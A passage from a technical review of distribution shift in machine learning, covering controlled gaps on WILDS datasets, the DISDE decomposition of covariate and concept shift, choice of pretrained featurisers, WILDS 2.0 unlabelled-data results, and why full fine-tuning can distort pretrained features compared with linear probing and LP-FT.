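For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues moved half the images from every test session into the training set, removed the same number of European images, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3%. The official model, trained only on European images, scored 49.6% on the same half. The controlled gap is therefore 13.7 points, little more than half of the plain gap of 25.9. The difficulty of the test sessions explains most of the difference between the two gaps. Even with training images from the same sessions, the detector did 13.8 points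 worse on the test sessions than the official model did on European ones.

Images from one session share a field, a sensor and often a day, so the mixed model in the controlled comparison was trained on wheat very like the wheat in its test images. The 13.7-point gap therefore measures how much performance drops without labelled images from the same session, which may be more than it drops without any from the same country.

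Results for individual sessions show how misleading a low score can be:

| Test session | Official model | Mixed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (25 May 2017, grain filling) | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (20 March 2020) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (2 April 2020) | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |

The Kansas images are fairly easy for a detector trained on similar ones, so nearly all of the official model's errors on them come from the shift. The Arizona images have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves, and they remain hard even for a detector trained on images from the same sessions. For the March session, this remaining difficulty lowers performance more than the shift does.

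Controlling for difficulty can also increase a gap. On RxRx1, accuracy drops 6.0 points, from 35.9% to 29.9%, in the train-to-train comparison and 9.9 points in the mixed-to-test comparison, which controls for difficulty. Koh and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the test batches, which contain slightly more of the best-recognised cell type and slightly less of the worst. On FMoW, the same control shrinks the drop in worst-region accuracy from 26.0 points to 16.3. Average accuracy falls by only 6.7 points without the control and 4.4 with it, so most of the loss is in Africa, the worst region.

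The official Camelyon17 gap is a train-to-train figure, and its in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The 22.9-point gap therefore reflects new slides and new patients as well as a new hospital. As a partial control, Koh and colleagues added one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the added slide supplied less than 2% of the training patches. Results varied widely between the ten training runs, but the increase is about three times its standard error.

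At least 12 points of the Camelyon17 drop are therefore due to the shift, judging by the one slide they picked. The shift probably accounts for more than that, because a single slide cannot represent a hospital. The fine-tuned CLIP model scored 96.0% at the same hospital, which also suggests that the hospital's patches are not especially hard.

### Shifts that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues considered several other datasets but left them out of WILDS, some because performance barely fell. In BDD100K, a collection of driving images, the task was to identify the kinds of object in each picture, and they found no substantial drop across users, weather, times of day or locations. They also tested models on Yelp restaurant and business reviews from new users and later years, and on Amazon reviews from new product categories and later years. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops.

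Other candidate datasets had large differences in performance that could not be attributed to a shift. In the New York police stops, for example, models perform worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who make up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation.

In the ENCODE-DREAM challenge, a model predicts where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in cell types it has not seen. Koh and colleagues usually found a gap between ID and OOD scores, but they could not train one model that worked on all the cell types, even with every type in the training data. Difficulty also varied widely between splits. We can't tell how much the shift lowers performance without a model that does well when the shift is absent.

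WILDS includes only shifts that lower performance, so it can't show how common such drops are. The datasets it excluded can't show this either, because the team presumably looked for shifts where it expected performance to drop. Amazon reviews met the benchmark's criteria when the test data came from new reviewers, but not when it came from new product categories. On BDD100K, classification was unharmed, but earlier studies found that the same kinds of shift did lower performance on detection and segmentation. Since a drop depends on the particular split, task and model, it is risky to call a whole field or dataset "shifted".

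### Changed inputs or a changed relation to the label

A developer cannot tell from the size of a drop how to repair it. Researchers commonly distinguish covariate shift ($X$-shift), in which the inputs change, from concept shift ($Y \mid X$-shift), in which the same input goes with different labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE, a method that divides a drop between the two.

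Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the target distribution, with input densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when the label comes from $P$ or from $Q$. The two losses can be compared only on inputs that occur in both distributions, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ that favours such inputs:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

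The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs: } P \text{ to } S} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relation to the label}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs: } S \text{ to } Q}$$

Suppose that 80% of the photographs from known cameras are sharp and 20% are blurred, and that new cameras have the opposite mix. A model misclassifies 5% of sharp and 20% of blurred photographs from known cameras, and 10% of sharp and 30% of blurred photographs from new ones. The formula for $S$ gives equal shares of sharp and blurred photographs.

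| Mix of photographs | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cameras (80% sharp) | known cameras | 8% | |
| Shared (50% sharp) | known cameras | 12.5% | +4.5 |
| Shared (50% sharp) | new cameras | 20% | +7.5 |
| New cameras (20% sharp) | new cameras | 26% | +6 |

Of the 18-point rise, 10.5 points come from having more blurred photographs and 7.5 from doing worse on photographs of the same kind. The densities are unknown for real data, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. They weight each training example by the probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the training data, assuming an even mix of the two sources. Examples that could have come from either source dominate the estimate. The method needs only enough labelled target data to evaluate a model.

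Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts constructed from US census data. A model that predicted employment without data on education was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to concept shift, because people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of employment in the two states. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. For a model trained mostly on people aged 25 or under, DISDE attributed the loss of accuracy to a change in the inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

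They also applied DISDE to FMoW, using the featuriser's output in place of the raw image, and compared ERM with DANN, which trains the featuriser to make training and target images hard to tell apart. With ERM, most of the drop came from changed features. DANN reduced that part, but the relation between features and labels became less stable, and its target accuracy was no better. Both models used the same images and labels, so the split depends on the features as well as the dataset.

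DISDE also does not replace a controlled ID comparison. If annotators labelled the target data more carelessly, the loss on the same inputs would rise and DISDE would attribute the increase to concept shift, even though training on target data would not help. DISDE is harder to apply when training and target inputs hardly overlap. For example, a classifier could probably recognise Camelyon17's test hospital from the stain alone, which would leave few shared examples to compare.

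### How common each kind is

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to tabular data, mostly from the US census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift accounted for over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs in their results, although their introduction gives 80%. When a model for predicting income moved from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the drop. Moving from 2010 to 2017 data on public health insurance lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that drop.

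In an August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift was still the most common kind. The original 169 pairs, like the WILDS datasets, were selected for large drops, so the percentages do not describe shifts in general.

They probably do not describe WILDS either. Liu and colleagues suggest that tabular data is prone to concept shift because important variables are missing, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what determines its label. That seems right for images of wheat heads and tumours. Amazon and PovertyMap are more likely to be exceptions, because two reviewers can write the same words but give different star ratings, and similar roofs can belong to households of different wealth in different countries.

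Liu and colleagues also measure the cost of a shift by relative regret, which compares the source-trained model $f_P$ with the best model for the target:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P(X), Y)]}{\min_f \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)]} - 1$$

The test-to-test comparison can be written as a ratio of errors. This ratio was small for the demographic splits of several popular tabular benchmarks, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women, so those splits are weak tests of robustness.

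### More detailed diagnoses

An average can hide a serious drop in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital readmission model whose accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. Its method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup because of covariate or concept shift. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the drop. A variable remains a possible cause unless the test rules it out, so a small sample may leave many candidates for an expert to check.

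This kind of analysis suits tabular data better than images. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes an earlier method that also works at the level of variables. It handles images and text only after another step has reduced them to a few features or interpretable concepts.

Some methods look for concept shift by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that such a test can raise a false alarm when only the inputs have changed, because the model makes errors on inputs unlike any it has seen. In the paper's experiments, the proposed measure and one other separated concept shift from input changes perfectly, while the rest did not. The same concern applies to the procedure for credit-risk models in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework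 for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026). It tests for changes in the population first and attributes whatever remains to the model, including any population change that the early steps miss.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the DISDE split to language models that stand in for consumers in market research. If the simulated panel has too many young city-dwellers, a company can reweight the answers. But if the simulated city-dwellers are also keener to buy than real ones, the company needs real responses to correct that error.

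## Choosing a pretrained featuriser

The drops in the previous section were measured with one default network per dataset, and most of those networks were pretrained on other data. Changing the featuriser or its starting weights can affect the OOD score more than most training methods do.

### The default networks

| Dataset | Default network | Input | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | 448 × 448 photo | ImageNet |
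| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121 | 96 × 96 patch | random |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | 256 × 256, three channels | ImageNet |
| OGB-MolPCBA | five-layer graph isomorphism network | molecular graph | random |
| GlobalWheat | Faster R-CNN detector | field photo | ImageNet |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | up to 300 tokens | general English text |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121 | 224 × 224 photo | ImageNet |
| PovertyMap | ResNet-18 | 224 × 224, eight channels | random |
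| Amazon | DistilBERT | up to 512 tokens | general English text |
| Py150 | CodeGPT | blocks of 256 tokens | public source code |

ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks, and the number in each name is how many layers the network has. DistilBERT is a compressed version of the language model BERT. All ten choices date from 2020 or 2021, and most were small even then, so that university groups could afford to train them.

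Models for Camelyon17 start from random weights to match the rules of its main leaderboard. Networks pretrained on photographs take red, green and blue channels, while PovertyMap images have seven channels from the Landsat satellite and an eighth for light at night. Using such a network on PovertyMap therefore means either rebuilding its first layer or discarding useful data. In the original experiments, removing just the night-light channel lowered the OOD correlation by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas.

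iWildCam has a similar complication. Top entrants in the competition behind the dataset used MegaDetector, a network that finds animals in camera-trap pictures, and classified only the cropped animal. The WILDS baselines leave it out, partly because its training images are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult. The leaderboard accepts entries that use it but marks them as such.

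### How the code separates featuriser and head

The example code in the WILDS repository builds its networks with the function `initialize_model`. By default it returns a whole network, but with `is_featurizer=True` it returns the featuriser and the head as two modules. For a ResNet-50, it removes the final layer, leaving a network that outputs 2,048 features, and creates a new linear layer that turns these into one score per class. To try another featuriser, a researcher supplies a module that turns a batch of inputs into vectors and records the length of those vectors.

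ERM and Group DRO need only the final predictions, so they work without the split. CORAL and DANN need the features themselves. Both methods add a penalty to the loss on labelled data:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, \xi(B_L, B_U)$$

Here $B_L$ and $B_U$ are the features of a labelled and an unlabelled batch, $\xi$ measures how much they differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$ of the two batches:

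$$\xi = \lVert \mu_L - \mu_U \rVert^2 + \lVert C_L - C_U \rVert_F^2$$

DANN trains a second network to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples by their features. The term $\xi$ is the negative of that network's loss, so the total loss falls when the features make the two kinds of example harder to distinguish. Neither method is easy to apply to GlobalWheat, where the network has to locate many objects in each image.

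*Invariant Risk Minimization* also defines its method, IRM, in terms of a featuriser and a head, but the usual penalty can be computed from the predictions alone.

### Kinds of pretraining

In supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a network learns to sort photographs into named categories. Its features therefore keep what helps distinguish those categories, such as the texture of fur or the shape of a wheel, but may discard details that matter in a tissue slide.

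Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. SwAV, for instance, makes several altered copies of an image by cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it. The network assigns each copy to one of a set of learnt clusters and is trained to give copies of the same image the same assignment. In the related DINO family, one network is trained to match the output of a second network on different crops of the same image. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's.

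The alterations largely determine what such a featuriser ignores. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem with two classes and two domains. Contrastive training, which pulls altered copies of an example together and pushes other examples away, reached its optimum on one domain and classified it perfectly, but got every example in the other domain wrong. With stronger alterations, which connected examples of the same class across the two domains, it got every example right. The problem was designed to make this point, but it explains why recolouring might help when slides vary in stain but not when no alteration imitates the shift.

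Wei and colleagues also plotted the features of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings from PACS. In the pretrained network, images of one class were scattered but connected across training and test domains. After training with ERM, many images of different classes overlapped in the middle of the plot. For this reason, their method keeps the trained features close to the pretrained ones. The plots suggest that a pretrained featuriser may contain useful structure that further training can damage, although a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional features is weak evidence by itself.

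Image-text pretraining uses pictures with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the features of each picture close to those of its own caption. This allows zero-shot prediction, meaning classification without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP compares the image features $v$ with the text features $t_j$ of every class $j$:

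$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how confident the output is. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "deer" and 0.25 with "boar". The model predicts deer at either temperature, with a probability of 99% when $\tau = 0.01$ and 62% when $\tau = 0.1$.

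A zero-shot model never trains on the WILDS training domains, so it cannot learn a spurious correlation from them, though it may still have learnt one from its web pretraining data. It also needs class names that are meaningful in ordinary captions, so it is of little use on RxRx1, where the classes are 1,139 genetic treatments.

The usual pretraining method for text is masked language modelling. The training code hides some of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. BERT learnt this way, and DistilBERT is derived from BERT.

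Any of these methods can also be applied to images or text from a single field, such as pathology slides or photographs of living things. A model pretrained this way should have more relevant features, but it also learns patterns in the field's data, including differences between hospitals or cameras.

### The WILDS 2.0 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues ran the broadest test of unlabelled data on WILDS, with over 600 experiments on eight datasets. They used unlabelled examples from the test domains where available, such as 600,030 additional patches from Camelyon17's test hospital. For iWildCam they used images from 3,215 other cameras, and for CivilComments they used comments without identity annotations. None of the unlabelled examples overlap with those used for scoring.

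Besides CORAL and DANN, they tested three self-training methods, in which a model learns from its own labels for the unlabelled examples, called pseudo-labels. Pseudo-Label creates new labels in every batch and ignores those in which the model has low confidence. FixMatch does the same, but labels a lightly altered copy of each image and trains on a heavily altered one. Noisy Student trains a teacher model until it stops improving, then keeps the teacher's labels fixed while training a student on them with altered images and randomly deleted features. The student then becomes the next teacher.

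The remaining two methods, SwAV and masked language modelling, are forms of pretraining. Both started from the dataset's default weights and continued pretraining on the unlabelled examples. The featuriser then received a new head and was trained on the labelled data in the ordinary way.

Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and chose between them using the OOD validation set. Methods that used unlabelled data got about twice as much compute as ERM. SwAV pretraining took another three days on four GPUs for each dataset, which was too long for them to tune it, so better settings might have improved its results.

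The table gives OOD scores in the official metrics. Empty cells mark combinations the team did not run, mostly because a method did not suit the task.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap | GlobalWheat | OGB-MolPCBA | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 0.50 | 50.5 | 28.3 | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| ERM, augmentation | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 0.49 | | | | |
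| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 0.36 | | 26.6 | | 53.3 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 0.33 | | 20.4 | | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 | | 42.7 | 19.7 | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 0.30 | | | | |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 0.42 | 49.3 | 27.5 | | |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 0.45 | | | | |
| Masked language modelling | | | | | | | 65.7 | 53.9 |
| ERM, true labels for the extra data | 44.0 | | 58.7 | | | | 69.4 | 56.4 |

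The ERM score for CivilComments is higher than the 56.0 in the previous section because these runs sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

Augmentation means training on randomly altered images, here with flips, changes of colour and contrast, rotations, shifts and a blanked-out square. It raised the Camelyon17 score by 11 points without extra data. Some of the alterations change colour in much the way that stains differ between hospitals. The gains on iWildCam and FMoW were between one and two points, little more than the variation between three training runs.

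On Camelyon17, SwAV raised OOD accuracy by another nine points. ID accuracy rose much less, from 90.6% to 92.3%, so the gap between training hospitals and unseen ones almost closed. The standard deviation between runs also fell from 7.4 to 2.0 points, which matters because results on this dataset can vary greatly with the random seed.

Noisy Student was the best method on FMoW, three points above augmented ERM. SwAV's gain there was half as large and may be noise. Like Noisy Student, FixMatch uses pseudo-labels and altered images, but it did worse than augmented ERM on both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that changing the pseudo-labels in every batch may hurt performance, because the model then trains on its own early errors.

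No method improved on augmented ERM for iWildCam, even with 819,120 extra unlabelled images. The images came from neither the training nor the test cameras, so the featuriser could not learn what the test locations look like. In earlier work, self-training succeeded mostly with unlabelled data that resembled the labelled data more closely.

SwAV lowered the correlation on PovertyMap from 0.49 to 0.45, even though the dataset had unlabelled images from the test countries. One possible reason is that SwAV teaches the network to ignore changes of colour. The colour of roofs and crops can be evidence of wealth, whereas stain colour in pathology is mostly a nuisance. PovertyMap is a regression task, but this cannot explain the drop, since SwAV pretraining does not depend on the final task.

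Continued pretraining of DistilBERT on about eight million sequences of masked comments or reviews made no clear difference on the two text datasets, where scores fell by less than a point. Earlier work had found gains from the same procedure on biomedical and computer-science papers. BERT's original training text was probably closer to online comments and reviews than to research papers, so there would be less left to learn. Both WILDS scores also measure performance on the groups or users the model does worst on, and more text of the same general kind may not help them.

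Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on the shift from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, a popular benchmark of everyday objects. FixMatch raised accuracy from ERM's 35.9% to 50.2%, and every other method except CORAL also beat ERM. The team tuned the methods on labelled sketches, as earlier papers had done, which inflates their measured accuracy. A method's rank on DomainNet poorly predicted its rank on WILDS.

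### What the missing labels were worth

Four of the datasets had hidden labels for the "unlabelled" examples, so Sagawa and colleagues could train on those examples with their labels. On FMoW, this raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%. These examples came from the test years, so this was close to training without a shift. The best method without the hidden labels gained three points, compared with 24 with them.

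The iWildCam result is more surprising because the extra images came from cameras outside the test set. Adding labels for 710,668 of them raised macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0. Images from more cameras can therefore improve performance on new cameras, but no method tested in 2021 achieved that benefit without the labels.

Gao and colleagues later fine-tuned a CLIP model that reached 43.5 on the same test cameras, almost exactly what the ResNet-50 reached with all those additional labels. CLIP is also a larger network, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement. Still, Sagawa and colleagues had concluded that the broad pretraining then available was insufficient for WILDS, because models that started from ImageNet or BERT weights generalised poorly. That conclusion holds for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, but it is too pessimistic about later pretraining.

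Labels helped less with text. With 1.5 million labelled comments, the CivilComments score rose by only 2.8 points. On Amazon, where the score depends on individual users, 268,761 labelled reviews by the test reviewers raised it from 54.2% to 56.4%, while 2.9 million reviews by other people, more than ten times as many, gave 54.7%.

### How far the starting weights alone move a score

Changing only the initial weights, to ones pretrained with SwAV, raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 82.0% with augmented ERM to 91.4%. The network, the labelled patches and the final training procedure were the same.

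SwAV's gain on Camelyon17 combines the benefit of any pretraining with the benefit of having seen the test hospital, because the comparison network started from random weights. On iWildCam and FMoW, the comparison network already had ImageNet weights, and SwAV's gain was small or negative. WILDS 2.0 also contains 1.8 million unlabelled patches from Camelyon17's training hospitals. Pretraining on those alone would separate the two benefits, but the team used only one source of unlabelled data per dataset.

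Differences in starting weights also make results harder to compare between papers. On DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues got 39.7% with Noisy Student, while an earlier paper had reported 32.6%. They attribute the difference to starting from ImageNet weights, since the other team trained from scratch.

The same problem arises whenever a recent Camelyon17 score is compared with the original 70.3%. A new training method that reaches 90% from a pretrained network may have contributed nothing, since CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning reached 96.0%. The relevant baseline is ERM from the same weights, with the same augmentation and tuning budget.

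### Pathology models and the signature of the hospital

Pathology now has its own large featurisers, trained on unlabelled slides. Their features also encode where a slide came from, which is a drawback for Camelyon17, although these models otherwise seem a natural choice for it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) evaluates ten publicly available models using a robustness index, which compares how strongly biology and medical centre influence which images have similar features. A value above one means that biology dominates, and only one model scored above one, by a small margin. Classifiers built on the features tended to confuse a cancer type with other types from the same centre.

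PathoROB, a benchmark from the same year, extended the comparison to 20 models and slides from 34 medical centres. All 20 models had robustness deficits, some much smaller than others. Measuring how a model handles a change of hospital is therefore a better way to choose one than going by its size or popularity.

A featuriser that encodes the hospital does not necessarily produce a classifier that relies on it. The head has a reason to use the hospital only if it helps to predict the label, for example because one centre treats more advanced cancers. In Camelyon17, every hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so knowing the hospital does not by itself help with the label. (Stain colour can still mislead a model there, as Gao and colleagues' experiments showed.)

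The official split may therefore understate the danger of hospital signatures. A featuriser can score well on the split but fail when the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training set. The altered version of Camelyon17 in *CIV-DG* comes closer to testing that risk.

### Wildlife models

BioCLIP applies CLIP's method to ten million images of plants, animals and fungi, paired with text that includes their taxonomic classification. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) compares it with more general models on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images from the American Southwest. The results are therefore not iWildCam scores, but the problem is similar.

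They cropped every picture to the animal and ran each model in several ways, including zero-shot and with an adapter, a small set of trainable layers on top of frozen features. They trained the adapter on 230,971 pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania and, for reference, trained others on American pictures. Each cell below gives accuracy first at the cameras that supplied the American training pictures, then at other American cameras.

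| Featuriser | Zero-shot | Adapter trained in Africa | Adapter trained in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.1% / 34.7% | 27.5% / 16.2% | 79.5% / 69.1% |
| Long-CLIP, which accepts longer descriptions | 42.4% / 37.6% | 30.4% / 18.7% | 79.1% / 69.2% |
| BioCLIP | 21.1% / 14.5% | 14.2% / 8.6% | 77.1% / 63.5% |

BioCLIP was by far the worst zero-shot model despite its biological training. A likely reason is that its training images don't look like the dark, blurred crops from camera traps. With an adapter trained on American pictures, it came within six points of CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a featuriser when a task has labelled training data, because it depends on how well the text matches the images as well as on how informative the features are.

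Training on African pictures made all three models worse on American ones. The CLIP adapter classified 84.8% of new Serengeti pictures correctly, but only 16.2% of the American pictures. This fall can't be attributed to geography alone, because most of the species changed too. The African data has 46 classes and the American data 16, and an adapter trained on zebras and wildebeest has seen few, if any, bobcats or raccoons. The change in species is milder in iWildCam, where every species in the test set also appears in training.

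Santamaria and colleagues designed WildIng to reduce the dependence on appearance by adding text. A vision-language model describes the animal in each picture, and a text encoder turns the description into features. To score a species, WildIng compares both the image and the generated description with a description of that species, then averages the two similarities. After training on pictures from Africa, WildIng reached 50.1% and 40.0% on the two American test sets. The best competitor, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the Serengeti pictures with a safeguard against forgetting, got 43.7% and 40.2%.

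Much of WildIng's advantage over Long-CLIP, its base model, comes from the wording of the class descriptions. Long-CLIP alone got 46.7% and 37.2% without further training when the descriptions mentioned a camera trap. When an open language model replaced ChatGPT in writing the species descriptions, WildIng's accuracy fell below 30% on the first test set. Because the results are so sensitive to the descriptions, they may not carry over to another set of species.

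These experiments give no reason to prefer BioCLIP on iWildCam just because it specialises in living things. The fair test is to train a head on each candidate's features, using the same labelled images, and compare macro F1 on the validation cameras.

### Satellite models

A featuriser that works well on one of the two satellite datasets may be of little use on the other. FMoW images are ordinary high-resolution colour pictures, so CLIP and networks pretrained on photos can process them unchanged. A model for PovertyMap has to use infrared and night-time light in much coarser images, where each pixel covers an area 30 metres across.

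The WILDS 2.0 results are a reason for caution about satellite pretraining in general. Pretraining on unlabelled images from the test years or test countries gave at most a small gain on FMoW and none on PovertyMap. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets may give better results.

The source of the pretraining images also needs checking. WILDS removed images taken after the training period from FMoW's training set, but those images remain in the public collection the dataset came from. Pretraining a satellite model on that whole collection exposes it to images from the later years, even without labels. Its score is then comparable to the scores of WILDS 2.0 methods that used unlabelled test-period images, not to the score of a model that had only older images.

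## Training the head, the featuriser, or both

After choosing a featuriser and attaching a new head, a researcher has to decide which weights to train on the labelled data. Linear probing trains only the head. Full fine-tuning trains the whole network, and has long been the default because it usually gives a better ID score. However, it can give a worse OOD score than linear probing from the same starting weights.

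### The three procedures

In linear probing, the researcher runs the training examples through the frozen featuriser and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features. For most tasks this is logistic regression. There is little to tune except the penalty that keeps the head's weights small.

Full fine-tuning starts with the pretrained featuriser and a head whose weights are random or zero, then updates both together by gradient descent. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters more here because large updates can overwrite what the featuriser learnt in pretraining.

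In LP-FT, the researcher first trains a head on the frozen featuriser (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. The second stage usually needs a lower learning rate than full fine-tuning from a random head.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the three procedures. On most datasets they tried six learning rates for each form of fine-tuning and trained for 20 or 50 passes through the data. They kept the learning rate and stopping point with the best accuracy on ID validation data. On ImageNet, where the featuriser was a CLIP vision transformer, they used these settings:

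| Procedure | Learning rates tried | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 | 10 |
| LP-FT, first stage | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 5 |
| LP-FT, second stage | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 | 5 |

Practitioners already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb before Kumar and colleagues explained why it might help under distribution shift. Others soon adopted it for WILDS. For example, *lo-fi* (2022), a paper on distributed training, used it to fine-tune CLIP on FMoW and iWildCam.

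### How fine-tuning distorts features

The explanation is easiest to see in a model where the featuriser is just a matrix $B$ and the head a vector $v$, so that the prediction for input $x$ is $v^\top B x$. For one training example with label $y$ and squared loss, the gradient with respect to the featuriser is

$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

A step along this gradient changes the features of another input $u$ in proportion to $x^\top u$. If $u$ is at right angles to every training input, its features never change. But all inputs share the head, which adapts during fine-tuning to the new features of the training inputs. At test time, it may be applied to features that have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

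Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true label is their sum. Pretraining has already found the right feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with label 1, and the head starts at 0. Write the feature as $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at 1. The training loss is $(v b_1 - 1)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps (gradient flow) follows

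$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\,b_1 \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\,v \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

The first two equations imply that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training ends when the model fits the example, which happens when $v b_1 = 1$. These two conditions give $b_1^4 - b_1^2 - 1 = 0$, so $b_1^2 \approx 1.618$.

| Method | Head | Feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
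|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.786 | 1.272 and 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| LP-FT | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training example perfectly but gets $(0, 1)$ wrong. The head and the first weight both grow to fit the example, which leaves the head too small for $(0, 1)$, and the second weight doesn't grow to compensate. Stopping early would make this worse, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.786. LP-FT changes nothing after its first stage, because the error and the gradients are then zero.

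Full fine-tuning also does little damage when the head starts close to the right value. If the head starts at 0.9, the prediction for $(0, 1)$ after fine-tuning is 0.954.

### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear featurisers with squared loss and gradient flow. The true label must be a linear function of $k$ good features, and the pretrained featuriser must be within a distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal one. The training inputs span only $m$ of the $d$ input dimensions, with $m < d - k$, while the OOD inputs vary in every direction. The head starts at random or at zero. (The example above has too few dimensions to meet the condition on $m$, but the mechanism is the same.)

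At every moment of full fine-tuning, the OOD loss then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and $w_\star$ holds the weights of the true function. The angle $\theta$ is the largest one between the directions the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data, and its cosine must be positive. The quantity $\varphi$ measures how wrong the starting head $v_0$ is compared with the ideal head $v_\star$:

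$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|$$

A better starting head lowers the bound, which is the argument for LP-FT. The bound is uninformative when $\epsilon$ is large, because the right-hand side is then negative. In a second theorem, the OOD loss of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. On ID data, full fine-tuning has the lower loss if the features are imperfect, because only full fine-tuning can correct them.

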